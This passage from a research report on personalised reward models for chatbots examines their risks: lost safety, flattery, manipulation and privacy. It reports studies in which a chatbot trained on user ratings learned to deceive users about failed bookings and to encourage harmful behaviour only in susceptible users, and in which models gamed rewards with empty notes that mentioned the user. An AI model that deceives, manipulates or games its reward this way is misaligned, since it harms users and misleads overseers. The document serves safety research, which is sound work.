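According to Kirk and colleagues, products usually personalise answers by adding information about the user to the system prompt, the instructions given to a language model before a conversation. A memory feature or a personality setting can work this way without a reward model for that user. The studies of FSPO, PReF and *PRISM-X* do not document a deployed product with a separate reward model for each user. A company could have one without announcing it, because customers see only the answers.

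The poor result for prompting in *PRISM-X* doesn't show that these products would do better with personal reward models. Prompting produced the shortest answers of the four, averaging 262 characters, and adjusting for length removed most of its disadvantage. The test also used open models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and a stronger model might make better use of a description.

The amount of computation could matter as much as the quality of the answers. The user descriptions averaged 175 or 581 tokens (words or word fragments), compared with the equivalent of ten for the personalised model. A reward model for each user would add little to the prompt, but best-of-16 sampling requires generating 16 answers for every one shown. If personal rewards improve on pooled ones by as little as individual training did in *PRISM-X*, many providers may not find the extra computation worthwhile.

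Users seem fairly willing to supply the comparisons. On average, participants in *PRISM-X* rated the acceptability of methods that ask for their judgments or stated preferences at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits.

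## Evidence of harm from fitting a model to one user

Fitting a reward model to one person could make it less safe, more flattering or easier to exploit, and it leaves the provider holding data about that person's tastes. Hardly any of the evidence for these harms comes from models adapted from a few comparisons. Researchers have measured reduced safety and the exploitation of errors in other kinds of personalised reward model. The evidence on flattery, manipulation and privacy comes from chatbots, recommender systems and language models trained on feedback.

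### Lost safety and general quality

A reward model has to judge some things that aren't a matter of taste, such as whether a calculation is correct or whether an answer would help someone commit a crime. Further training on one person's preferences can make these judgments worse, even when the preferences are only about style, because the model uses the same parameters for both.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets. The first was Reddit TLDR, limited to its five most active annotators. The second was a version of PersonalLLM in which each of eight reward models simulates one user. The third, P-SOUPS, simulates users with opposite preferences for expertise, level of detail and style.

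To look for side effects, the researchers further trained a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, using each dataset. They then scored it on RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model recognises the better answer on questions where personal taste matters little. The table gives accuracy in per cent after training on the two simulated datasets. The last column shows how well each model predicted the users' own choices.

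| Model | PersonalLLM: safety | PersonalLLM: reasoning | P-SOUPS: safety | P-SOUPS: reasoning | P-SOUPS: users' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92 | 84 | 92 | 84 | 51 |
| Pooled | 83 | 75 | 70 | 58 | 49 |
| Shared, with the user's ID in the prompt | 83 | 75 | 70 | 54 | 50 |
| Separate model for each user | 88 | 83 | 82 | 77 | 66 |

Dong and colleagues call these losses a "personalization tax" and report a safety loss of up to 20%, but the separate models lost at most 10 points on safety. The separate models' only 20-point loss was in ordinary chat, where accuracy fell from 96% to 76% on P-SOUPS. The pooled model lost about twice as much on safety as the separate models on both datasets, and on Reddit TLDR it lost 5 points while the separate models lost none.

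Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the further training, not from fitting individuals. The model with user IDs predicted only half of the choices on P-SOUPS, so it had learned nothing about individual users, yet its safety score fell as far as the pooled model's. Contradictory labels are a likely cause, since users with opposite tastes push the shared parameters in opposite directions. The separate models may also have changed less because each had less training data.

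*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a language model on harmless examples is enough to disrupt its refusals. Even when the model was fine-tuned on 100 examples chosen to conflict as little as possible with its safety training, more than half of the test attacks succeeded.

How far this applies to few-shot reward models depends on what they change for each user. LoRe and PReF fit only the user weights for a new user, so adapting to that person can't damage the underlying network. LoRe's weights are also never negative and add up to 1. If its two basis functions put a safe answer ahead of an unsafe one by 1 point and 3 points, the safe answer therefore leads by between 1 and 3 points for every user. PReF allows negative weights, and in the same example weights of 1 and −0.5 would put the unsafe answer ahead by half a point. LoRe is protected only if its basis functions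 rank the two answers correctly, and they learn from many users' comparisons, which may contradict one another as they did for Dong and colleagues' pooled model.

Dong and colleagues tested one meta-learned method, Group Preference Optimization, though they give no RewardBench scores for it. On PersonalLLM it predicted 83% of a new user's choices after 30 comparisons, against 74% for the pooled model. Across the eight original users, both models averaged 72%, but their accuracy differed widely for some individuals. For the user who disagreed most with the others, accuracy was 35% with the pooled model and 81% with the meta-learned one. For another user it fell from 82% to 46%, which is worse than guessing. This drop is the most direct sign of harm from a meta-learned method in these studies, although it concerns one simulated user.

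Methods that read a user's history as text carry a different risk. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tested chatbots with benign stored memories of the user. In most categories of harmful request, they complied more often than they did without memories. Safety fell most in systems that stored detailed episodes and least in one that stored more abstract memories. FSPO might have the same weakness, but its published tests do not cover it.

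### Flattery and false beliefs

A few comparisons may not be enough to tell whether a user likes warmth or agreement. If the reward model learns to reward agreement, a language model trained on its scores will confirm the user's mistakes.

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. This is the best-known case of flattery from user feedback, though it involved no personal reward model. OpenAI first said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In May it explained more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened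 the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. A method that raises users' ratings can evidently make answers worse for them, which is a reason to be cautious about the win rates of FSPO and PReF. OpenAI reported that memory had made flattery worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. It has not published how much each change contributed.

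The GPT-4o case also supports the reply to critics of personalisation that a model trained on everyone's feedback flatters users too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) measured how strongly pooled data favours agreement. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points, with the rest tied. The gap was similar in a dataset from Anthropic but only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew annotators from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate, but it also rose to 23.4 points when Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims.

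Where two Chatbot Arena answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model pooled across users would score that answer ln(0.59/0.41) ≈ 0.36 higher. The same 59% could come from a population in which a fifth of users choose the more agreeable answer 95% of the time and the rest have no preference. A perfectly personalised model would then score the more agreeable answer 2.9 higher for the first group and no higher for the second. In that case, personalisation would reduce flattery slightly for most users but increase it greatly for those who reward it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures don't show how much users differ in this respect.

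Several studies have tested whether information about the user makes a chatbot more agreeable. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 people, about 90 queries each. They gave five models this history, or a memory profile based on it, and asked them for advice on personal conflicts. A language model judged whether each reply suggested that the user had done anything wrong.

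Adding a memory profile raised excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but did not change it significantly for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. The full history raised Llama 4 Scout's agreement by 25%, but an artificial conversation unrelated to the user raised it by 15%, so more than half of that effect may have come from the length of the input alone.

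Bhattacharjee and colleagues distinguished warranted from unwarranted agreement. They wrote 3,298 messages that invite a chatbot to endorse a doubtful claim, each suited to a particular artificial persona. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that persona before the message raised unwarranted agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the effect came from the match between profile and message. The increase shrank to between 1.8 and 3.9 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

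Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found more mixed effects in nine models. A user profile made the models more emotionally supportive. They accepted the user's view of the problem less often when giving personal advice, apparently because the profile gave them grounds for a different diagnosis, but they became more open to the user's position in debates. On factual questions, the profile had no systematic effect.

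The choice of profiles may explain part of the disagreement between the last two studies. Kelley and Riedl assigned profiles at random, so a profile rarely had anything to do with the question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message to suit its persona, which gave the model evidence that the user wanted agreement. A real user's questions would also match their history, but most would not be designed to invite flattery.

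All three studies gave an existing chatbot information about the user, and none trained a reward model on the user's choices, so they are most relevant to methods that read the user's history as text, such as FSPO and P-GenRM. Here too, the cause may be more general than personalisation. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), when the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, models sided with the outside source more often. These models may give too much weight to anything in their input, including the user's opinion. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes a related failure, in which personalised models answer factual questions incorrectly, in line with the user's history.

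For methods that store user weights, the danger depends on whether some mixture of the basis functions rewards agreement. A developer could check this by adapting the model to artificial users who always choose the agreeable answer, then testing it on false claims. None of the studies of these methods covered in this report describes such a test.

### Manipulation of susceptible users

A system trained to earn good ratings can do so by giving better answers or by influencing the person who gives the ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn to influence its raters. They trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

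In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, and they rated it well if it encouraged them. In another, an error that the user couldn't see prevented the chatbot from booking a ticket. The chatbot behaved almost entirely properly at first, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage the harmful behaviour and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

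Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, while the others gave good ratings for sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background details and gave harmful encouragement only to them. This is unsurprising if, for example, such encouragement gains 1 point with a susceptible user and loses 1 point with anyone else. Using it on everyone would then lower the average reward by 0.96, whereas using it only on the 2% would raise it by 0.02.

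Safeguards helped less than expected. Adding safety data to the training examples did little, even when it made up three quarters of them. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change, and they showed none when 2% of users were susceptible. A provider that checks only average behaviour could miss serious harm to a small group.

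The experiment used the ratings to train the chatbot directly, without a reward model. It also assumed that susceptible users reward harmful answers, and it used a language model to play those users. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real people sometimes behave this way.

Williams and colleagues also give a reason to expect more harm from personalisation. A model trained on the ratings of paid annotators usually has no information about the annotator, so it can learn only tricks that work on people in general, whereas a model with information about the user can learn tricks that work on that person. They expect the effects to be worse still with a separate model for each user, but they did not test this.

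A few-shot reward model might be less dangerous than one trained on a stream of ratings. If it learns from ten choices between podcast recommendations and then stays fixed, the language model can't raise its reward by influencing the user's later feedback. It can if the provider keeps updating the reward model from conversations with the personalised chatbot. Even a fixed reward model can favour harmful encouragement if it generalises badly from the user's preference for supportive answers.

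Later work studies people instead of simulated users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in the United States, Britain and India that measure changes in what participants believe and do about public policy, finance and health. It extends earlier tests of Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, so it examines whether language models can manipulate people, not whether training on personal rewards makes them do so.

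### Errors that optimisation exploits

A simple case shows how much an uncertain reward costs when a system uses it to select answers. Suppose answers vary equally in all directions, and let θ be the angle between a user's true weights and the estimated ones. Choosing the best of 16 answers by the estimated reward then improves the user's true reward by an average of

1.77 cos θ

standard deviations. With two weights and five random comparisons free of mistakes, the estimate is off by 15 degrees on average, which lowers the gain only from 1.77 to 1.71. With an error of 60 degrees the gain is 0.88, and beyond 90 degrees the selected answer is worse than a random one.

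The pooled model is a fairer comparison than random choice. If its weights are 40 degrees from the user's, its gain is 1.36, so a personal estimate 60 degrees off does harm even though it beats random choice. Errors of this size are plausible because real choices contain mistakes and depend on more than two qualities. MRM's tiny inner steps give some protection by keeping each user's weights close to the shared starting point.

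*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) measured this kind of uncertainty in a method that blends several language models in proportions fitted to a user's comparisons. It estimated a range of plausible tastes for each simulated persona instead of a single best guess. Personas with narrower ranges tended to have higher win rates against an equal blend of the models, though only weakly in a story-writing task. There was little sign that more comparisons narrowed the ranges within the amounts of feedback tested.

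In the simple case, the reward model misjudges the user but correctly judges how detailed or plain each answer is, and the error wastes effort. Reinforcement learning can also exploit errors in how the reward model judges the answers. The closest evidence comes from *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which used a Bradley–Terry reward model to train a language model to give personalised answers. The language model learned to add a short note that explicitly mentioned the user's traits. The note raised the score considerably but improved the answer very little, and it also misled the language model that served as judge. A reward model that had to write a critique before scoring gave more robust scores.

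Here the system had a description of each user, so the shortcut was to repeat the description. A reward model fitted to comparisons might allow other shortcuts. For example, if a user's preferred answers all happened to contain a joke, the language model could add jokes to every answer.

Pooled rewards fail in similar ways. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to earn "love" reactions from users. Messages that earned this reaction often included an affectionate goodbye, and the share of the chatbot's answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% when training put the most weight on the reactions. At a lower weight, the share was 2.0% and the chatbot did not repeat the word obsessively.

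Noise in the preference data also lowers the number of candidate answers at which selection starts to do damage. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, and answers got worse once the system chose from more than 16 candidates. A pooled model can average out some mistakes over thousands of comparisons. With only five comparisons from one user, a single mistake is a fifth of the personal data, so the safe number of candidates might be smaller. To test this, researchers would have to vary the number of candidates and the number of comparisons together and ask the users themselves to judge the results.

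### What stored preferences reveal

The privacy risk depends on what the system stores. A leak from FSPO would expose the user's prompts and answers, including any questions about health or money, whereas VPL's codes and the user weights in MRM and LoRe contain no text.

The survey *Inference Attacks* (2024) describes a study in which Weinsberg and colleagues used logistic regression to infer people's gender from their film ratings. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) reports that a small set of users who had disclosed their gender was enough for such an attack, and that the codes recommender systems store for users can also leak private attributes. An attacker who had the codes and personal details of some users could try the same on a reward model's user codes.

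Very short records limit what an attacker can learn. After a single Adam step, MRM's two weights have only four possible settings, so they carry at most two bits about the user. A code with hundreds of numbers can carry more. Personalisation and privacy conflict because a fuller record of someone's taste also lets an attacker learn more.

Other attacks target the people whose comparisons trained the shared parameters. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) tested whether an attacker can tell if a particular comparison was in the training data. Language models trained directly on preferences with DPO were more vulnerable than models trained through a separate reward model. FSPO also trains directly on preferences, so it might be more vulnerable too, but the paper didn't test the attack on personalised models. The attack also doesn't apply in this form to unseen users, because their comparisons are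 never used to train the shared parameters.

An attacker might try to guess which answer someone chose. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) tests this by checking which of two answers the trained model favours, and compares the result with a model that never saw the choices. This baseline is needed because many choices are easy to guess from the answers alone. On PRISM, MRM's lead over a pooled model was only half a point, so access to someone's MRM scores would hardly improve a guess about a new choice. The choices used to adapt the model may be easier to recover, especially if the model has overfitted them.

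None of these attacks was aimed at a few-shot reward model, so the size of the risk is unknown. A provider could reduce it by keeping each user's comparisons and weights on the user's device. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) warns that under such arrangements, a provider that can't inspect the personalised model's answers may not notice when the model becomes less safe. The argument is conceptual and isn't backed by measurements, but Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which misled only 2% of its users, shows the kind of failure a provider could miss.

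## Individual preferences or a shared norm

Making personal reward models more accurate wouldn't settle how far a chatbot should follow its user's preferences. A perfectly accurate model of someone who enjoys flattery gives flattering answers a high score. A shared norm, meaning a standard for answers that applies to all users whatever their preferences, could rule such answers out. Most of the disagreement is about who should set the norm and how much it should cover.

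### The case for the individual

Pooled training settles disagreements between people with a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it ranks answers by their Borda count, so a developer who pools everyone's comparisons has adopted that rule, perhaps without noticing. The rule averages an answer's percentile in each person's own ranking, rather than the benefit each person gets from the answer, so it ignores how much people care.

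Suppose the college-advice chatbot's mention of the Pell Grant makes 80 of 100 students each lose 1 unit of benefit and the other 20 each gain 10. The mention brings a net benefit of 120 units, but the students would vote against it by 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit, even with unlimited data. A personal reward model can favour the grant information only for students who want it, so it doesn't need to weigh one group's gain against the other's loss.

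The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. Suppose 55 of 100 users rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, A, C. Averaged over the other two answers, A wins a comparison with probability 0.775 and B with probability 0.725, so A comes first. If the 45 pretend to like A least, A's average falls to 0.55 and B comes first. With a personal reward model, an unseen user who lies about A only gets worse answers, because their comparisons don't affect anyone else's scores.

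Defenders of personalisation also ask whose preferences the pooled data contains. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) describe a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which typically fewer than 100 people give the feedback, following guidelines from a few developers. They note that WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that searched the web, mainly gave Western reference points when asked what a wedding looks like.

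Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that the "average user" behind a pooled reward represents no real person particularly well. But Gârbacea would still keep universal safety constraints and allow individual variation only within them.

### The case for a shared norm

A comparison records the judgment of the person who made it, but the answer may also affect other people. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a user who adapts a language model to write misogynistic comments and posts them online. The women who read the comments supplied no comparisons, and a more accurate model of the user's taste would make things worse for them.

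Some harms appear only when many people's choices add up. One person who prefers answers that agree with their politics does little damage, but millions of such people could end up with fewer facts in common. Kirk and colleagues base this concern on experience with social media and don't estimate how likely or severe the harm would be with chatbots.

People can also be mistaken about what serves them. Someone who picks the more reassuring of two medical answers may not know that it is wrong, but the system will still treat the choice as a preference for reassurance. ChatGPT's flattering update in 2025 showed that users can like answers that serve them badly. Kirk and colleagues do not claim that users would endorse personalised answers on reflection, especially when a system infers preferences from behaviour.

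A defender of personalisation can reply that the system should ask people for their considered wishes. FSPO, for example, could let users correct its written description of them. This would help with careless choices, but a person's considered wishes can also conflict over time.

### Preferences that change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but complying would make her original instruction useless. Collecting more comparisons from Alice would not resolve which instruction the assistant should follow.

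The problem gets harder when the system itself can change what people want. Carroll and colleagues let a person's reward depend on their state of mind c, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. If c_t is the state of mind at step t, and the system gives answer y_t to prompt x_t, two possible goals for training are

real-time reward: Σ_t R(x_t, y_t; c_t)

initial reward: Σ_t R(x_t, y_t; c₀).

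Real-time reward judges each answer by what the person wants at that moment. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points for showing him the first one. But that first one converts him, and the system gains 100 points for each one after it. Converting Bob therefore increases the system's total reward whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on users' clicks optimise much the same objective.

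Initial reward seems safer because changing Bob's mind doesn't change the standard. It also most closely matches a few-shot reward model that learns from ten comparisons and then stays fixed. In an example of what Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in", a therapy chatbot has a personalised reward model for Charlie, who currently endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. Reinforcement learning over long simulated conversations would teach the chatbot to encourage these patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Collecting new comparisons later may not help, because by then he may confirm his old preferences.

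The risk depends on how the provider uses the reward model. Best-of-N sampling optimises only the current answer, so it does not select for changing someone's mind over several turns. It can still favour answers that have immediate appeal but later drawbacks. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks at first but later makes users trust the recommendations less.

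They compare eight possible goals and find a serious flaw in each. Some reward influence that people may not want, and others are so cautious that the best course is often to do nothing. One of the cautious goals requires that the person would judge the system to be at least as good as no system in every state of mind they could reach. This protects Bob from conversion, but it also means that the only acceptable behaviour in his case is to do nothing.

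These arguments don't favour a pooled reward model over a personal one. Carroll and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF also rewards a chatbot for persuading its raters, by flattery or by hiding information if necessary. A norm against all influence would go too far, since people use teaching and therapy chatbots partly in order to change. The examples do support a limit on influence that applies whether or not the user approves afterwards.

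### Personalisation within bounds

Kirk and colleagues first proposed three tiers of limits on personalisation in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), where no tier can permit what a higher one forbids. The highest tier is the law, which forbids adapting a model to produce material such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each developer sets its own limits. One might allow "anti-woke" jokes or far-left politics, while another might allow only centrist positions. Users can change whatever remains, such as reading level and style.

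The middle tier is the hardest to defend because it leaves the most contested questions to companies. One objection to pooled rewards is that a few developers decide for everyone, and the middle tier answers it only where users can choose between providers with different limits. Political philosophy doesn't settle the matter either, since on Kirk and colleagues' reading, Mill's harm principle could allow any personalisation that harms nobody else, while Sandel and Habermas together might require it to serve the common good.

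According to Kirk and colleagues, by 2024 OpenAI offered fine-tuning, specialised assistants and a memory feature. Users could also use prompts to request almost any style within the terms of service.

A system can also respect disagreement without giving each person a separate reward. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralism. The table applies them to an invented population in which 70% favour compulsory voting and 30% oppose it.

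| Kind of pluralism | Answers about compulsory voting | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Every answer presents both positions | Which positions are reasonable |
| Steerable | Each answer reflects a chosen perspective, such as the user's | Which perspectives a user may choose |
| Distributional | 70% of answers are in favour and 30% against | Which population to match |

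*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalisation as steerable pluralism and lists personalised reward models among the methods for it. But the last column shows that every version needs some shared decision. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or a substantial part of the population would agree with it, and they allow extra restrictions for safety. They also warn that a badly drawn boundary can treat weak positions as equal to strong ones.

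For political questions, the Overton approach of presenting several views in one answer has an advantage over a personal reward because the user also sees opposing views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to answer this way. The approach makes less sense for matters of taste, since an answer can't be both short and long. A chatbot could reasonably use personal rewards for style and the Overton approach for contested questions.

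Using a shared norm also requires choosing which community's norm to use. *Whose Norms?* (2026) studies cases where a user's culture and personal preferences may conflict, and notes that people can accept, negotiate or depart from the norms around them. A provider that replaced a worldwide norm with a national one would still misjudge users who reject their country's customs.

### The norm in the starting point

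A provider that uses meta-learning has already taken a position in this dispute, because each new user starts from a population standard. With MRM, a user who has given no comparisons gets exactly the shared starting weights, and a user who has given two or three gets weights close to them. Those starting weights depend on whom the developer recruited.

In the earlier 70/30 population, people who like short answers have a brevity weight of +1 and the rest have −1. If training starts everyone at the average weight, a new user begins at 0.4. If each inner step then covers 20% of the distance to the user's own best fit, someone who likes long answers has a weight of 0.12 after one step and still gets short ones. A second step brings the weight to −0.10, which favours long answers. If the developer had recruited equal numbers of each group, the starting weight would have been 0 and one step would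 have been enough.

The same comparisons from the same person can thus lead to different answers depending on who else took part. People whose preferences are far from the average must also do more work before the system suits them. Kirk and colleagues worry that this burden will fall particularly on minority communities, because a product's defaults are less likely to fit them.

A shared norm would remain even without a learned initialisation. PReF doesn't use one, but its shared basis functions still determine which preferences the model can represent.

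MRM's extra weight on hard-to-fit users is also a choice about fairness. It resembles the view that a society should give priority to its worst-off members. Cai and colleagues identify hard-to-fit users only by their high loss, which can come from carelessness or a taste for hateful answers as well as from the preferences of a neglected minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

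The extra weight may also bring back an incentive to misreport. A group of training users who exaggerated their preferences in the same way could push the shared parameters in the direction they wanted, for as long as the model predicted their choices badly. An erratic user also gains influence, but doesn't push the parameters in a consistent direction.

Giving too much priority to the worst-served users can reduce accuracy even for them. In tests on PRISM with eight users per batch, Cai and colleagues varied the share of users that counted as hard. Setting it to a tenth gave lower accuracy than setting it to a half, both overall and for the worst-served tenth and fifth of users.

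### Keeping user weights near the shared ones

The mildest way to limit personalisation is to pull each user's weights towards the shared starting weights w₀. The system fits w by minimising

L(w; S(u)) + (κ/2)‖w − w₀‖²,

where κ sets the strength of the pull. Suppose there is one weight, and four comparisons provide as much evidence as the pull. After n comparisons, the weight has moved n/(n + 4) of the way from the shared value to the user's own best fit. This is 50% after four comparisons and 91% after 40. The pull guards against overfitting, but someone who keeps choosing flattering answers will eventually overcome it.

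A fixed maximum distance gives a firmer guarantee. If no user's weights can be further than R from w₀, personalisation can change the reward gap between two answers by at most R‖d‖, where d is the vector of differences between the answers' basis scores. In the earlier safety example, two basis functions put a safe answer ahead by 1 and 3 points, so ‖d‖ ≈ 3.16. With starting weights of 0.5 each, the safe answer leads by 2. A limit of R = 0.6 allows a change of at most 1.90, so the safe answer stays ahead for every user. This limit rules out weights of 1 and −0.5, for example, which would have put the unsafe answer ahead. However, it restricts harmless tastes as much as dangerous ones.

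Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF with a similar penalty, although theirs pulls towards zero. MRM takes only a few small steps for each user, which also keeps users close to the shared starting point. Both teams measured how well their methods served users' preferences, which doesn't show whether a shared norm survives adaptation. Cai and colleagues mention regularisation across users as a possible remedy for bias but did not test it for that purpose.

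### A personal score and a floor

Another design keeps two separate scores and adds them:

r(x, y; u) = r_shared(x, y) + λ r_personal(x, y; u).

The personal weight λ controls how closely the system follows the user's preferences. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. Answer A points out the problems and scores 2.0 on the shared reward and 0 on the personal one. Answer B flatters the user and scores 0.5 on the shared reward and 2.0 on the personal one. A's total is always 2.0 and B's is 0.5 + 2λ, so B wins once λ exceeds 0.75.

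Choosing one safe λ for everyone is hard because personal scores can differ in scale. If the model gave B a personal score of 4.0, as it easily could for a user whose choices all point one way, B would win for any λ above 0.375. Capping the personal score would reduce this problem.

With a floor on the shared score, the system first removes every answer that scores below, say, 1.0 on the shared reward, then picks the highest total among the rest. This excludes B at any personal weight but still leaves room for personalisation. For example, a third answer, C, describes the same problems more gently and scores 1.2 on the shared reward and 1.5 on the personal one, so it remains eligible.

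| Personal weight λ | A | B | C | Winner without a floor | Winner with a floor of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | A | A |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.95 | A | A |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 | C | C |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 | B | C |

With the floor, a user who likes encouragement gets the gentle answer at any personal weight λ, but without it they get the flattering answer once λ exceeds 1.4.

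A fixed floor is unreliable because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. If we added 1 point to every shared score for this prompt, the scores would fit the comparisons equally well, but B would pass. A relative floor avoids this problem. For example, the system could remove answers that score more than 1 point below the best candidate, which also excludes B here. But if all the candidates are bad, the best of them still passes, so safety also requires ratings of single answers.

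The shared score must also represent the norm that the provider wants to enforce. Choices pooled across users tend to favour agreeable answers, so a reward model trained on them might give flattery a passing score. Setting a minimum on that score would then enforce popular taste rather than a standard of honesty or safety.

An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues bears on this design, though it did not use personal rewards. They used a dataset in which people judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, then tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one, and how accurately it judged helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

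| Training and scoring | Harmful answer preferred (%) | Helpfulness accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness judgments only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmlessness judgments only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both, with one ordinary score | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Mixing judgments of helpfulness and harm let helpfulness make up for harm in a quarter of cases. A more cautious method predicts a range of scores for each answer and uses a value near the bottom, so an answer scores well only if it does well by both standards. This roughly halved the failures but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points.

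The model trained only on harmlessness did far better on jailbreaks but was useless for judging helpfulness. This suggests using such a model to screen out harmful answers and a different one to rank the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention combining separate models, but point out that this requires a record of which standard raters applied in each judgment. They didn't test whether reinforcement learning would find harmful answers that the harmlessness model overrates.

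### Adding a norm to meta-training

Cai and colleagues state that MRM doesn't explicitly enforce limits based on social norms or safety. They suggest adding a shared safety model to filter answers, or building constraints into meta-training, but they tested neither.

Meta-training offers a natural place for such a constraint, because the outer loop already judges the model after adaptation. Let N be a set of comparisons on which the norm fixes the better answer for everyone. The outer loop could minimise

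Σ_u [L(θ_u; Q(u)) + μL(θ_u; N)],

where θ_u stands for the parameters adapted to user u and μ sets the importance of the norm. Training would then favour starting weights and basis functions that can adapt to a person without reversing the agreed comparisons. This is still only a penalty averaged over the training users. Someone with more extreme tastes could push the model past it, so a provider would need a floor as well.

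### Limits on topics

A provider can also decide which questions to personalise by multiplying the personal part of the combined score by a switch g(x), which is 1 for permitted topics and 0 for the rest. Where g(x) is 0, MRM would use its starting weights and FSPO would leave the user's comparisons out of the input.

Switching between individual preferences and a shared norm by topic depends on sorting prompts correctly, and many prompts involve more than one topic. A request for a podcast about vaccines, for example, concerns both taste and health. A user's past comparisons of political podcasts could also affect the answer to an apparently neutral request for a book, so the provider would have to filter the comparisons as well as the prompts.

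Limiting which qualities users can personalise, rather than which topics, would avoid some of this. Users could change tone and length on any subject, while the weight on accuracy stayed fixed. That requires basis functions with known meanings, which MRM and PReF don't have.

Except in their test on PRISM, Singh and colleagues left value-based personalisation out of their research on FSPO and kept to recommendations, where they expected any reinforcement of bias to be harmless. They acknowledge that FSPO could create echo chambers in political use and that they did nothing specific to prevent it. They limited only what they studied, and the method itself would personalise political answers as readily as podcast recommendations.
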